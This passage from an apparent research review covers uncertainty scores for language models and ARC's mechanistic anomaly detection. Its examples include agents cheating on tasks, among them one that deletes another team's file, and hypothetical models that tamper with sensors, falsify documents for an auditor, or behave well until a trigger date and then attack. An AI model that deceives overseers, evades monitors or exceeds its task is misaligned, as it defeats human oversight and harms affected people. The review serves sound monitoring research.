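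The average of the ten error rates is 0.22. A score that put all six right answers first would get 0.11, the best possible value, and a random order would get 0.40 on average. Researchers call this average the area under the risk–coverage curve and use it to compare scores without choosing a threshold.

If the score is output confidence, the third answer is a confident error, and an ordinary filter lets it through. A second score would be useful if it detected errors like this one.

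### Masking attention heads at random

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, propose such a score. They call it ASMI, for Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information, and compute it in four steps:

1. Let the model write its answer as usual.
2. In one layer, about 60% of the way through the network, switch off each attention head with a probability of 15%. The models they tested have 32 heads per layer, so this removes about five.
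3. Run the damaged model over the same answer and record the probabilities it gives to the possible tokens at each position.
4. Repeat with 40 random masks and measure how much the results disagree.

The measure of disagreement at each position is the mutual information between the choice of mask and the next token:

MI = H(average of p_s over all masks) − average over all masks of H(p_s)

Here p_s is the list of token probabilities under mask s, and H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

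MI measures disagreement between the damaged models and excludes uncertainty that they share. For example, suppose two masks produce two damaged models, and the possible answers are "garden" and "bedroom". If both models give "garden" 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1, each has an entropy of 0.325 and their average has the same entropy, so MI is 0. If one gives "garden" 0.9 and the other gives "bedroom" 0.9, each still has an entropy of 0.325, but their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693, so MI is 0.368. If both give 50/50, MI is again 0, even though both are uncertain.

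Some conflicts are harmless, such as one between "sleep" and "sleeping", so the main version of the score multiplies MI by 1 − A, where A is close to 1 when the damaged models favor similar tokens. It then averages the result over the answer.

The layers below the masked one need to run only once, but with the 40 partial runs, scoring an answer takes about 16 times as much computation as a single pass. ASMI requires no training and no labels for the answer it judges, although the team compared labelled results at four depths to choose which layer to mask.

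### What masking adds to confidence

Kim and colleagues tested four small base models, which are text predictors that have not been further trained to act as assistants. Three of their four datasets supply a passage to answer from: CoQA (conversations about a text), SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and BabiQA (simple artificial stories). For the fourth, TriviaQA, the models had to answer from memory.

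The best version of ASMI matched or beat the best of 17 other methods in eight of the twelve combinations of model and passage dataset. It was statistically significantly better in three and significantly worse in four. One of the main alternatives was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. The main version of ASMI needs only one answer, which is an advantage where sampling is slow.

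A score could rank answers well using only information that confidence already provides. On CoQA, the disagreement between masks had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with ordinary entropy. The team therefore predicted each ASMI score from output confidence and entropy, and tested whether the remainder still separated wrong answers from right ones. For the two Qwen3 models, the AUROC of this remainder was about 0.60 on BabiQA, 0.52 to 0.55 on CoQA, and 0.50 to 0.51 on TriviaQA. On SQuAD it was 0.54 for the larger model, and for the smaller model it was 0.55 with one random draw of masks and 0.50 with another.

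Masking helps, but the effect is clear only on BabiQA. The other passage results are either barely distinguishable from chance or indistinguishable from it. The team also chose BabiQA for detailed analysis because ASMI's lead over confidence was largest there, which probably makes the method look better than it would on a new dataset.

The practical benefit appears among confident answers. The team kept the more confident half of Qwen3-4B's answers, then used either ASMI or entropy to choose half of those to withhold, leaving a quarter of the total.

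| Dataset | Error rate in the confident half | After filtering by ASMI | After filtering by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

For every 1,000 BabiQA questions, the confident half contains 500 answers, 80 of them wrong. Filtering these by ASMI leaves 250 answers with 14 errors, and filtering by entropy leaves 250 with 23. ASMI roughly halves the error on CoQA and cuts it by more than half on BabiQA, but entropy alone achieves a good part of the reduction. ASMI also withholds many correct answers, 184 of the 250 it removes on BabiQA.

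Few systems answer only a quarter of their questions. When the team added ASMI to a trained selector that used confidence and entropy, the error rate did not fall at 70%, 80% or 90% coverage. They think this is because the signal is concentrated among confident answers, where a selector fitted to all answers can't exploit it. That may be right, but there is no evidence yet that masking would help a developer who wants a system to answer most questions. Masking looks more useful where a wrong answer is so harmful that the system should answer only when it has very good grounds.

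### Where masking fails

Kim and colleagues correctly expected ASMI to fail on questions that a model answers from memory. On TriviaQA, its versions ranked errors no better than output confidence did, and usually worse. They attribute this to models storing facts largely in MLP layers and retrieving them with attention heads. Damaging the heads tests the retrieval, which can work the same way whether or not the stored fact is correct.

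They tried to confirm this by removing the passages from SQuAD. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, ASMI scored 0.054 below confidence without the passages, which was a significant difference, and 0.034 below with them, which was not. These gaps are close, and ASMI didn't beat confidence in either case, so this is weak support for the explanation. The contrast between TriviaQA and BabiQA is much larger, though those datasets differ in other ways too.

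ASMI also failed with Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, where switching off heads hardly changed the output, whether the answer was right or wrong. It scored 0.27, compared with 0.58 for confidence on the same scale. A developer could notice this problem without labels, because nearly every answer would score close to zero. The team suggests checking for it before relying on the method, but has only this one example, found after the fact.

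Fragility and unusualness are related but different. ASMI compares a model with damaged copies of itself on a single input, so it has no reference set. If a model normally depends on one head to copy a name, its answer will be fragile even though the computation is ordinary. An unusual computation with plenty of backup would not be fragile. The difference matters on TriviaQA. Removing the two or more heads that mattered most to each of the most fragile tokens changed the prediction more often there than on any passage dataset. Heavy dependence on a few heads was common on TriviaQA, and it didn't help detect errors beyond those that confidence and entropy already showed.

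The same masks could also help detect unusual processing. For each token, the team estimated how much each head mattered by comparing the masks that removed it with those that kept it. The team used these estimates only to study why ASMI works, but a developer could record them for a reference set and flag answers that depend on unexpected heads.

### Confident errors that don't move

If confident errors were generally fragile, small disturbances of other kinds should expose them as well. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, tested this on yes-or-no factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment added a little random noise to the numbers representing the input text and measured the sensitivity

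S = (distance the final-layer activations move) / (size of the noise)

If confident errors were fragile, S should be clearly higher for them than for confident correct answers. It was higher by 2.2% in Llama-3.1, 6.1% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.4% in Qwen2.5, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. For Llama and Qwen, the data rule out a difference of more than 10% in either direction, while the DeepSeek result is inconclusive.

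This is good evidence against assuming that a wrong answer must be unstable, but it conflicts with the ASMI results less than it seems to. The questions had no passages, and ASMI also fails on questions of that kind. The noise disturbed the input instead of removing heads, and S measures how far the activations move, whether or not the movement affects the answer. Okutomi also seems to have sorted the questions by whether another model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered them correctly. That model supplied all the recorded answers in the main part of the study. If so, the result is weak evidence about how the three models process their own mistakes.

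In the same study, GPT-4.1 mini got 63.9% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. A prompt that let it abstain and told it to check for uncertainty before answering cut confident errors from 21.1% of questions to 6.4%, but the model then answered only 57.1% of questions and got 67.4% of those right. If the prompt didn't change the answers themselves, about 59% of the answers the model withheld would have been right, so it chose which ones to withhold only slightly better than at random.

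Training a model to be an assistant makes the problem harder by increasing the number of confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, asked without supporting passages. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The count rose from 97 to 1,366 for Mistral-7B and from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. Across the five pairs, it grew by a factor of 10 to 35.

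For two of the tuned models, the team then filtered the answers that had passed the 0.95 threshold. Withholding the least certain fifth raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen. A perfect filter withholding the same share would have reached about 93% and 92%. The filters used output confidence and entropy, so the result shows that those signals help little once confidence is very high, but not that masking heads would do equally badly.

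Sampling new answers didn't help either. When the team sampled ten for each question that the tuned models had got confidently wrong, about 70% of the errors persisted. Agreement among the samples detected confident errors with an AUROC of only 0.54 in Mistral and 0.52 in Qwen. Two measures of the internal computation, the layer at which the answer settles and how sharply the top token's lead grows in late layers, also did worse than output entropy.

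*The Alignment Paradox* reports that in Mistral-7B, after further preference training, simple classifiers trained on activations from a layer three quarters of the way up separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.79. This suggests that the paper's conclusion that the internal representations give no early warning of a confident error is too strong. The activations contain information about these errors, but detecting it required classifiers trained on labelled examples.

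For some deployed models, confidence is almost useless as a filter. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small language model, run on users' own devices, whose confidence stays near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy. It made up answers to 69% of 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. A second signal would be most valuable for a model like this, but we don't know whether ASMI would work on tuned models. Kim and colleagues excluded them, reasoning that tuning changes what attention heads specialize in.

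### When a disturbance adds information

As with the name-completion circuits, a disturbance may show only that the model's top answer had a small margin over the next one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) makes this precise for image classifiers. Kalita and Singh changed each image slightly in six ways, including a two-degree rotation and a light blur, and scored how stable the predicted class and its probability were.

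Let γ be the margin, and let Δ be the list of changes that a disturbance makes to all the class scores. The disturbance can change the predicted class only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of that list, the square root of the sum of its squares. If the top two scores are 5 and 3, the margin is 2 and the length must be at least 1.41. The cheapest way to change the prediction is to lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 1.

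The model's ordinary output already contains the margin, so the disturbance can add information only if it moves the scores of wrong answers differently from those of right answers with the same output. Among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the movement barely detected errors, with an AUROC of 0.515 (0.5 is chance). Across 16 combinations of a convolutional network and a dataset, the full consistency score had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for output confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

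The disturbance did help when something had inflated the model's confidence. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin, presumably because it removes some of the noise that caused the error. The score also detected images that an attacker had altered to make the model confidently wrong. For the smallest alterations, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, which is worse than guessing.

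These gains are hard to use without knowing what has gone wrong with the input. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence, the AUROC rose by 0.13 after training on labelled images with the same noise as the test images, but by only 0.009 after training on clean images alone.

The inequality doesn't depend on what changed the scores, so it also applies to masked attention heads. ASMI can add information beyond confidence only if removing heads affects wrong answers differently from right ones that looked the same at the output. The test on the remainder measured roughly this, and found a small effect for answers based on a passage and none for answers from memory. Perhaps a few heads cause some confident errors about a passage by copying the wrong word, and removing them lets the model give the right one. In one BabiQA example, the model answered "bedroom" and most copies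 with heads removed did too, but a minority gave the correct answer, "garden".

### A guaranteed error rate requires labels

Kalita and Singh also use their inequality to guarantee stability without labels. They measure how far the six changes move the scores of unlabelled calibration images, then certify any new image whose margin is large enough. At one setting, the chance that an image is certified and still changes class is at most 5% if new images resemble the calibration ones.

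Predictions on certified images were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest, but the certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. On a set of retinal scans, one network recognized just 12% of the images showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. The network had learned to favor the common classes, and drusen made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images.

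No score that depends only on the model and its input can guarantee accuracy by itself. Suppose a country moves its capital. A model trained before the move still names the old capital, with the same activations, confidence and fragility as before, but that answer is now wrong. To learn how often answers with a given score are right, someone has to check a sample of them.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn such a sample into a threshold. For each candidate threshold, they count the n labelled answers that the system would give and the share R that are wrong. Because R may be low by luck, they calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, which in its simplest form is

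B = R + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

where γ is now the accepted chance that the bound is too low. They then choose the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping B below the target.

Suppose 20 of 400 answers are wrong and γ is 0.05. The observed error rate R is 5%, but the upper bound B is 11.1%, so a developer who wants an error rate of at most 10% couldn't use this threshold. With 100 errors in 2,000 answers, R is still 5% but B falls to 7.7%. The team's second method uses the exact distribution of error counts and gives a bound of about 7% for the sample of 400.

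They tested both on seven tuned models, using semantic entropy as the score. The table shows results for the exact method on multiple-choice common-sense questions, averaged over up to 100 random splits into calibration and test data.

| Model | Error with no abstention | 10% target: error, coverage | 5% target: error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2%, 87% | 4.4%, 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0%, 61% | 4.1%, 39% |
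| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1%, 13% | No threshold in 86 splits |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | No threshold in 66 splits | No threshold in any split |

The method can only choose among the rankings that the score provides. Where the model is weak or the score separates errors from correct answers poorly, the system answers few questions or reports that it cannot meet the target error rate. A better score would therefore let it answer more questions at the same guaranteed error rate. A signal like ASMI could help with this, mainly when the target is strict.

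The guarantee counts finding no threshold as a success, so it offers less protection when one is found. For Vicuna-13B at the 5% target, 14 splits produced a threshold, and the average error in those splits was 5.5%. The guarantee also requires a stricter bound when a developer tries many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold but kept the ordinary bound, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they tested. The guarantee can also fail under distribution shift, as can any threshold set on labelled data.

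Low error-rate targets also require many labels. A developer needs about 3,000 labeled answers, all correct, to be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than 0.1%.

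## The proposal to flag outputs produced for unusual reasons

Dong and Shinnou's guarantee requires someone to check a sample of answers and say which are wrong, so it doesn't help with an output that looks right to everyone who checks it. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) gives a simple example in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

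Neyman works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to keep powerful AI systems doing what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general problem for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted pictures look good to us. Some actions achieve this by tampering with the cameras. A year later, ARC proposed to detect such cases by asking why the model predicts a good picture, an approach it called mechanistic anomaly detection.

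### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. When it predicts pictures of a diamond, the diamond will usually be there, but a robber might swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the pictures would look the same. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC's Mark Xu explained that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well.

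ARC's plan has four steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. This is the trusted set.
2. Explain why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on this set, using only its weights and the inputs.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation covers that prediction.
4. If it doesn't, treat the prediction as suspect.

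The second step needs a detailed explanation because a picture of a diamond is a specific pattern of millions of pixels, the cameras have to agree from different angles, and the object has to look the same from one moment to the next. ARC wants an explanation that shows how the model's weights produce this pattern, rather than one that says training rewarded accurate predictions. If the model simulates physics, for example, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays stable between frames.

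Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The pictures still match, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation about stable atoms no longer applies. ARC argues that this explanation would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances can't rearrange its atoms, whereas here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. If the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason, ARC suggests, we could simply say that nobody had stolen it.

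ARC hoped that the same check would catch a model that behaves well only during training. Its example is a model whose goal is to maximize paperclips. The model predicts videos accurately during training in order to survive, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be active both times, but its answers on the trusted set depend on its beliefs about the world, while its later answers depend on what would help the rebellion.

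### Heuristic arguments

All of this depends on what counts as an explanation. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove much about a large network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for something weaker. They start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how the two are related, our best guess for the average of their product is

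E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

This is the presumption of independence. Xu illustrated it with two sensors in the vault, a camera and a scale. Each reports a diamond half of the time. If we write 1 for a report and 0 for no report, each sensor has an average of 0.5, and the rule predicts that both will report a diamond 25% of the time. On the trusted set, both do so 50% of the time. The difference is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together:

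E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

The covariance needs an explanation, which here is that a real diamond sets off both sensors. A heuristic argument describes a relation of this kind that the default guess leaves out. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and any number of such arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it would always give an answer, and it would revise that answer when given a new argument.

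An estimate that presumes independence can be badly wrong until someone points out a correlation. For example, the presumption implies that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a sensible estimator should have, such as being unaffected by irrelevant arguments. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six.

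For a neural network, the default guess would come from treating the activations as independent and calculating their averages layer by layer. Xu expected this to work fairly well when the weights are random. Training creates relations between the activations, and the heuristic arguments would have to account for them.

To turn this into a detector, Xu would first find an explanation that accounts for, say, 99.9% of the variation in the model's behavior on the trusted set. For each new output, the system would then search for an explanation that still reaches 99.9% on the trusted set but doesn't account for the new output. If there is one, the output depends on something that hardly mattered on the trusted set.

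Suppose the camera and the scale malfunction together in one trusted case in a thousand. An explanation can omit this coincidence and still reach 99.9%. If a robber makes both sensors report a diamond that isn't there, the coincidence is the only reason they agree. The explanation doesn't cover the coincidence, so the system raises an alarm.

Neyman argues that this would improve on looking for outliers among the activations. A simple outlier detector weights every direction in the activations equally, even though some affect the output much more than others. It could also miss an anomaly that shows up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three.

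### Jenner's restatement

In 2024 Erik Jenner, who was not affiliated with ARC, restated the problem without a formal theory of explanation. In his version, researchers have worked out which parts of a network matter on trusted inputs and how those parts depend on one another. They have never studied tampering, so they don't understand the parts that deal with it. When tampering occurs, one of those parts affects the output, and the researchers' partial account no longer predicts what the network does. They can notice this without knowing what the unexplained part does.

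Jenner's main observation is that no one needs to know what the other parts are for either. A record of which parts normally account for the output is enough, and a computer could produce that record without anyone interpreting it. The task then requires only a model, a trusted set and some way of describing the model's processing, such as an automatically extracted circuit or just the activations. Jenner considers methods that ignore the network's structure rather unprincipled, but expects them to be strong baselines.

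In this form the proposal resembles the error monitors in earlier sections, and Cheng and colleagues' digit monitor has all the same components, but the aim is different. In the vault example, the model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. If someone has successfully tampered with the cameras, that prediction is correct, so a perfect error detector would let it through, but an anomaly detector should flag it. An error detector should also catch the facts that Claude makes up about people with familiar names, whereas an anomaly detector need not, because the usual mechanism seems to produce them.

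In an example closer to practice, Jenner describes a human auditor who inspects a company run by AI agents. The developers train a model to predict the auditor's verdict. They also collect a set of trusted cases, which they watched closely enough to rule out any attempt to fool the auditor. In those cases, the auditor is satisfied because the agents did nothing seriously wrong. If the agents falsify documents, the auditor's satisfaction also depends on not noticing the falsification, which was never a factor in the trusted cases. When the model predicts a favorable verdict, the detector would check whether the prediction depends on this extra factor and, if so, prompt a more thorough audit.

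ARC also suggested ways to test whether a method can distinguish between possible reasons for an output. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may be portraying a character who doesn't, and the text could be the same either way. Backdoors make a cleaner test because the experimenter plants the second mechanism and knows which inputs trigger it.

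### Harmless things can be unusual too

ARC recognized from the start that its detector might also flag harmless outputs. If the trusted set included no attempts to rob the vault, a clever new defense against a robber could look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras.

The most detailed critique is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its plans. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond never leaves the vault, but nothing like this happened in the trusted set. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of a normal reason would include this case and exclude camera tampering. He expects false alarms over things as minor as a new type of drill, while others at ARC expected them only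 in stranger situations. No one can tell who is right without a working algorithm.

ARC has two main replies. One is to accept the alarms. Xu would list every mechanism that appears in the trusted set, have people inspect any output that uses a new one, and add the new mechanism to the list if it is harmless. Xu expects about one false alarm per million inputs if the trusted set has a million examples and new inputs come from the same distribution.

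This seems too optimistic. A single mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million cases will probably be in the trusted set, but there may be a great many rarer ones, and their rates add up. A standard estimate of the chance that the next case involves something new is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 20,000 mechanisms each appeared once in the million examples, about 2% of new outputs would involve a mechanism that isn't on the list. That could still be manageable if people can inspect the flagged outputs properly, but the proposal is meant to help with outputs that people can't judge by looking.

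ARC's more ambitious reply is that the diamond should appear on the sensors for the normal reason but is allowed to be in the vault for any reason. To test this, the system looks for an explanation that accounts for the camera and scale reports separately, then checks whether that explanation must also account for the two together.

Suppose the AI builds a wall to stop a robber, which never happened in the trusted set. To account for either sensor's report, the explanation has to include the wall keeping the diamond in place. The trusted set already requires the explanation to include the fact that a diamond in place sets off both sensors together. The joint report follows from these two facts, so the system doesn't flag the wall. If the AI tampers with both sensors instead, the explanation has to include each act of tampering, but nothing in the trusted set requires it to include their combined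 effect. The explanation can therefore leave out why both reports occur together, so the system flags the tampering.

Filan objected that both reports might have the same cause, which is that the AI wanted the diamond to look safe. Xu answered that an explanation has to describe the actual steps and that these would still be two separate acts, but was not sure this was quite right.

Matolcsi discusses a related idea from ARC, which is to undo half of what the AI did and check whether the cameras still agree. If the AI tampered with the cameras, they will contradict each other. If it honestly defended the diamond, the robber may get the diamond but the cameras will still agree. This fails when the robber is the one tampering and the AI is honestly protecting every camera. Undoing half of the AI's work then leaves half of the cameras unprotected, so they contradict each other and the honest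 defense looks like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this weakness and has no solution to it. The idea may also fail if the AI hires people to do the tampering, since half-completed hiring probably wouldn't produce contradictory pictures.

### One behavior, several good reasons

A diamond might appear safe for thousands of legitimate reasons, and the trusted set might include some tampering that nobody noticed. ARC handles both possibilities with a cautious rule. The developer chooses a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good reasons. The system flags a new output if at least one such set doesn't account for it.

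For example, suppose four separate reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. If ε is 1%, a set must cover 99% of the cases, so it can leave out only the rarest reason. Outputs that depend on that reason raise an alarm, whether the reason is tampering or unusual lighting. If ε is 10%, a set can also leave out the reason behind 9.5% of the cases, and one in ten ordinary outputs would raise an alarm.

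A small ε therefore means fewer false alarms, but the developer has to be confident that the trusted set is that clean. Even a tiny ε can allow false alarms if the behavior has enough causes. ARC's extreme example has a billion equally common causes and an ε of one in a billion, so any single cause could be the bad one. ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable. The developer could make ε smaller still, or have the AI choose plans that work for roughly the usual mix of reasons.

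The rule also needs explanations that work like sums, so that one can remove a term and see what is left. The test would be meaningless if an explanation could include or exclude individual cases at will. Ahmad and colleagues measured compensation, in which removing one component changes what others contribute. This suggests that real networks may not divide neatly into separate terms.

### Bad conduct in the trusted set

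Xu admitted not quite knowing how a developer could tell that a trusted set is clean. One suggestion was to compare the trained model with a version whose weights are still random. The random version can't carry out a coordinated attack on the sensors, so if the diamond appears for the same reason with both versions, that reason is probably innocent.

Some current models misbehave so often that an unfiltered record of their work would make a poor trusted set. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using. Averaged over 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

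Suppose a developer used Grok 4.7's runs as the trusted set without removing the cheating, and every run appeared to succeed. To allow for the cheating, ε would have to be at least 50.9%, so a set of reasons would need to cover only 49.1% of the runs. Either honest work or cheating would be enough by itself. The rule would then flag every new success, honest or not, because one of these two sets would fail to account for it. A simpler detector that measured distance from typical processing would probably make the opposite mistake and treat cheating as normal.

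Gray Swan measured what the agents did, not how they processed the task, so the claim that cheating would look normal internally is inferred from how common it was. Cheating could be common overall and still consist of many different methods, each rare. A developer who can recognize cheating, as Gray Swan did, can also remove those runs from the trusted set. Unrecognized cheating is the real problem, and we don't know how much of it there is.

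Matolcsi describes a version of the objection that would be harder to fix by cleaning the data. A model that always does whatever will gain it power behaves well in training and attacks people later for the same reason, so the attack is normal when explained at that level. Jenner raises the same concern but hopes that a good enough explanation would also have to include whether the model believes it can succeed.

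Filan described a similar case to Xu, in which the model checks the date every day, behaves well up to day 49 and attacks on day 50. Xu replied that if the trusted set stops at day 40, the explanation for the model's good behavior has to include that day 50 has not arrived. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the system can raise an alarm without knowing what the model is about to do.

This is a good answer, but it makes harmless novelty harder to deal with. Xu acknowledged that a model that had only seen dates before 2024 would also trigger an alarm on New Year's Day 2024. A more detailed explanation can expose more hidden conditions, but it also gives the system more facts that can change for harmless reasons. ARC would need a level of detail that flags the attack but not a new date, and Matolcsi sees no particular reason to believe one exists.

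### The explanation may be too hard to find

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says finding explanations is probably the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect it to be feasible. ARC was nonetheless optimistic in 2022. It had some plausible methods, which would learn useful features and work backwards from them through the model. It also argued that other approaches would probably fail in the known cases where these methods fail. If so, ARC's plan is no worse than the alternatives, but that is little reason to expect it to work.

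Even with an explanation, two mechanisms may be hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an example from number theory. Every prime number passes a quick check called Fermat's test, but so do some numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, when the test uses a starting number that shares no factor with them. They pass for a different reason, which the test result doesn't show. Mathematicians have better tests for primes, but ARC worries that a neural network might contain two mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart.

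Matolcsi also asks which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data, and nobody could derive that from more basic principles. Explanations therefore have to include some unexplained facts. But one of those facts could then be that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would be true of a deceptive model on the trusted set.

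Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. ARC used to think that an explanation could accept some facts about the computation itself, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now it wants to explain everything the network computes and take only facts about the data as given, preferring the simplest ones. An explanation could take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact, but not that a model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself. This makes it clearer what an explanation has to do, but also makes the explanation much harder to produce. Christiano expects the explanation of a trillion-parameter network to have roughly a trillion parameters too.

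### Where ARC stands in 2026

ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, lists it last among the five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks it as optional. It says that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But it also says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the writer can't begin to say how it would work. Some colleagues remain optimistic.

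ARC now concentrates on understanding why models perform well. The goal it adopted in 2025, described in *Competing with sampling*, is to learn about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million test runs will probably miss it. An estimate computed from the weights might catch it, since it doesn't need to see an example. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. It extends the two-sensor calculation by tracking averages, covariances and more complex relations from layer to layer. Trained networks are harder because training has given them structure, and according to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type.

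*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announced Christiano's return to the organization as executive director. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding those explanations is tractable. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

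Jenner's version can work with whatever descriptions of a model's processing researchers already have, so they can use it without waiting for any of this. They have begun testing it on language models that have two different ways of answering the same question.

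## Testing anomaly detectors on language models with two ways of answering

A detector of unusual reasons is hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows the model's reasons. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, avoids this problem by training models to answer accurately when the prompt names Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created twelve sets of questions for this training. Each question has two possible answers, and each set has its own rule for Bob. They call the trained models quirky.

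### Right answers for the wrong reason

One set contains questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. The model should answer correctly when the prompt names Alice, but when it names Bob, the model should say yes if the city is east of Greenwich.

| City | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |
| Buenos Aires | No | No |

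Bob is right about Tokyo and Buenos Aires only by luck, so an anomaly detector should flag all four of his answers, not just the two wrong ones. Bob can also be right in the arithmetic sets. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36, so he and Alice both reject 12 + 14 = 27.

Mallen and colleagues also split the questions by difficulty. Their trusted set contains only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and the detector has to distinguish Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers. Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number for sums, and on how small the population is for cities.

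### Mahalanobis distance

Many of the detectors in these tests use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the center of the trusted data, allowing for how those data usually vary:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new input and μ is the average list on the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. For two activations that each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula reduces to

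D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose ρ is 0.8, so the two activations are usually high together or low together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the center in a straight line, at about 2.8. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2), because it is unusual for one activation to be high while the other is low. A detector that checked each activation separately would treat the two points alike.

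In 2023, Mallen and colleagues applied this distance to the outputs of simple classifiers, one per layer, trained on Alice's easy questions to predict the right answer. The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95. Scores were close to 1 on most datasets and lowest on three where the models had not learned to answer very differently for Bob.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because a detector could get a perfect score just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice, every anomalous one contained Bob, and the trusted set contained only prompts with Alice.

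### A harder version with two models

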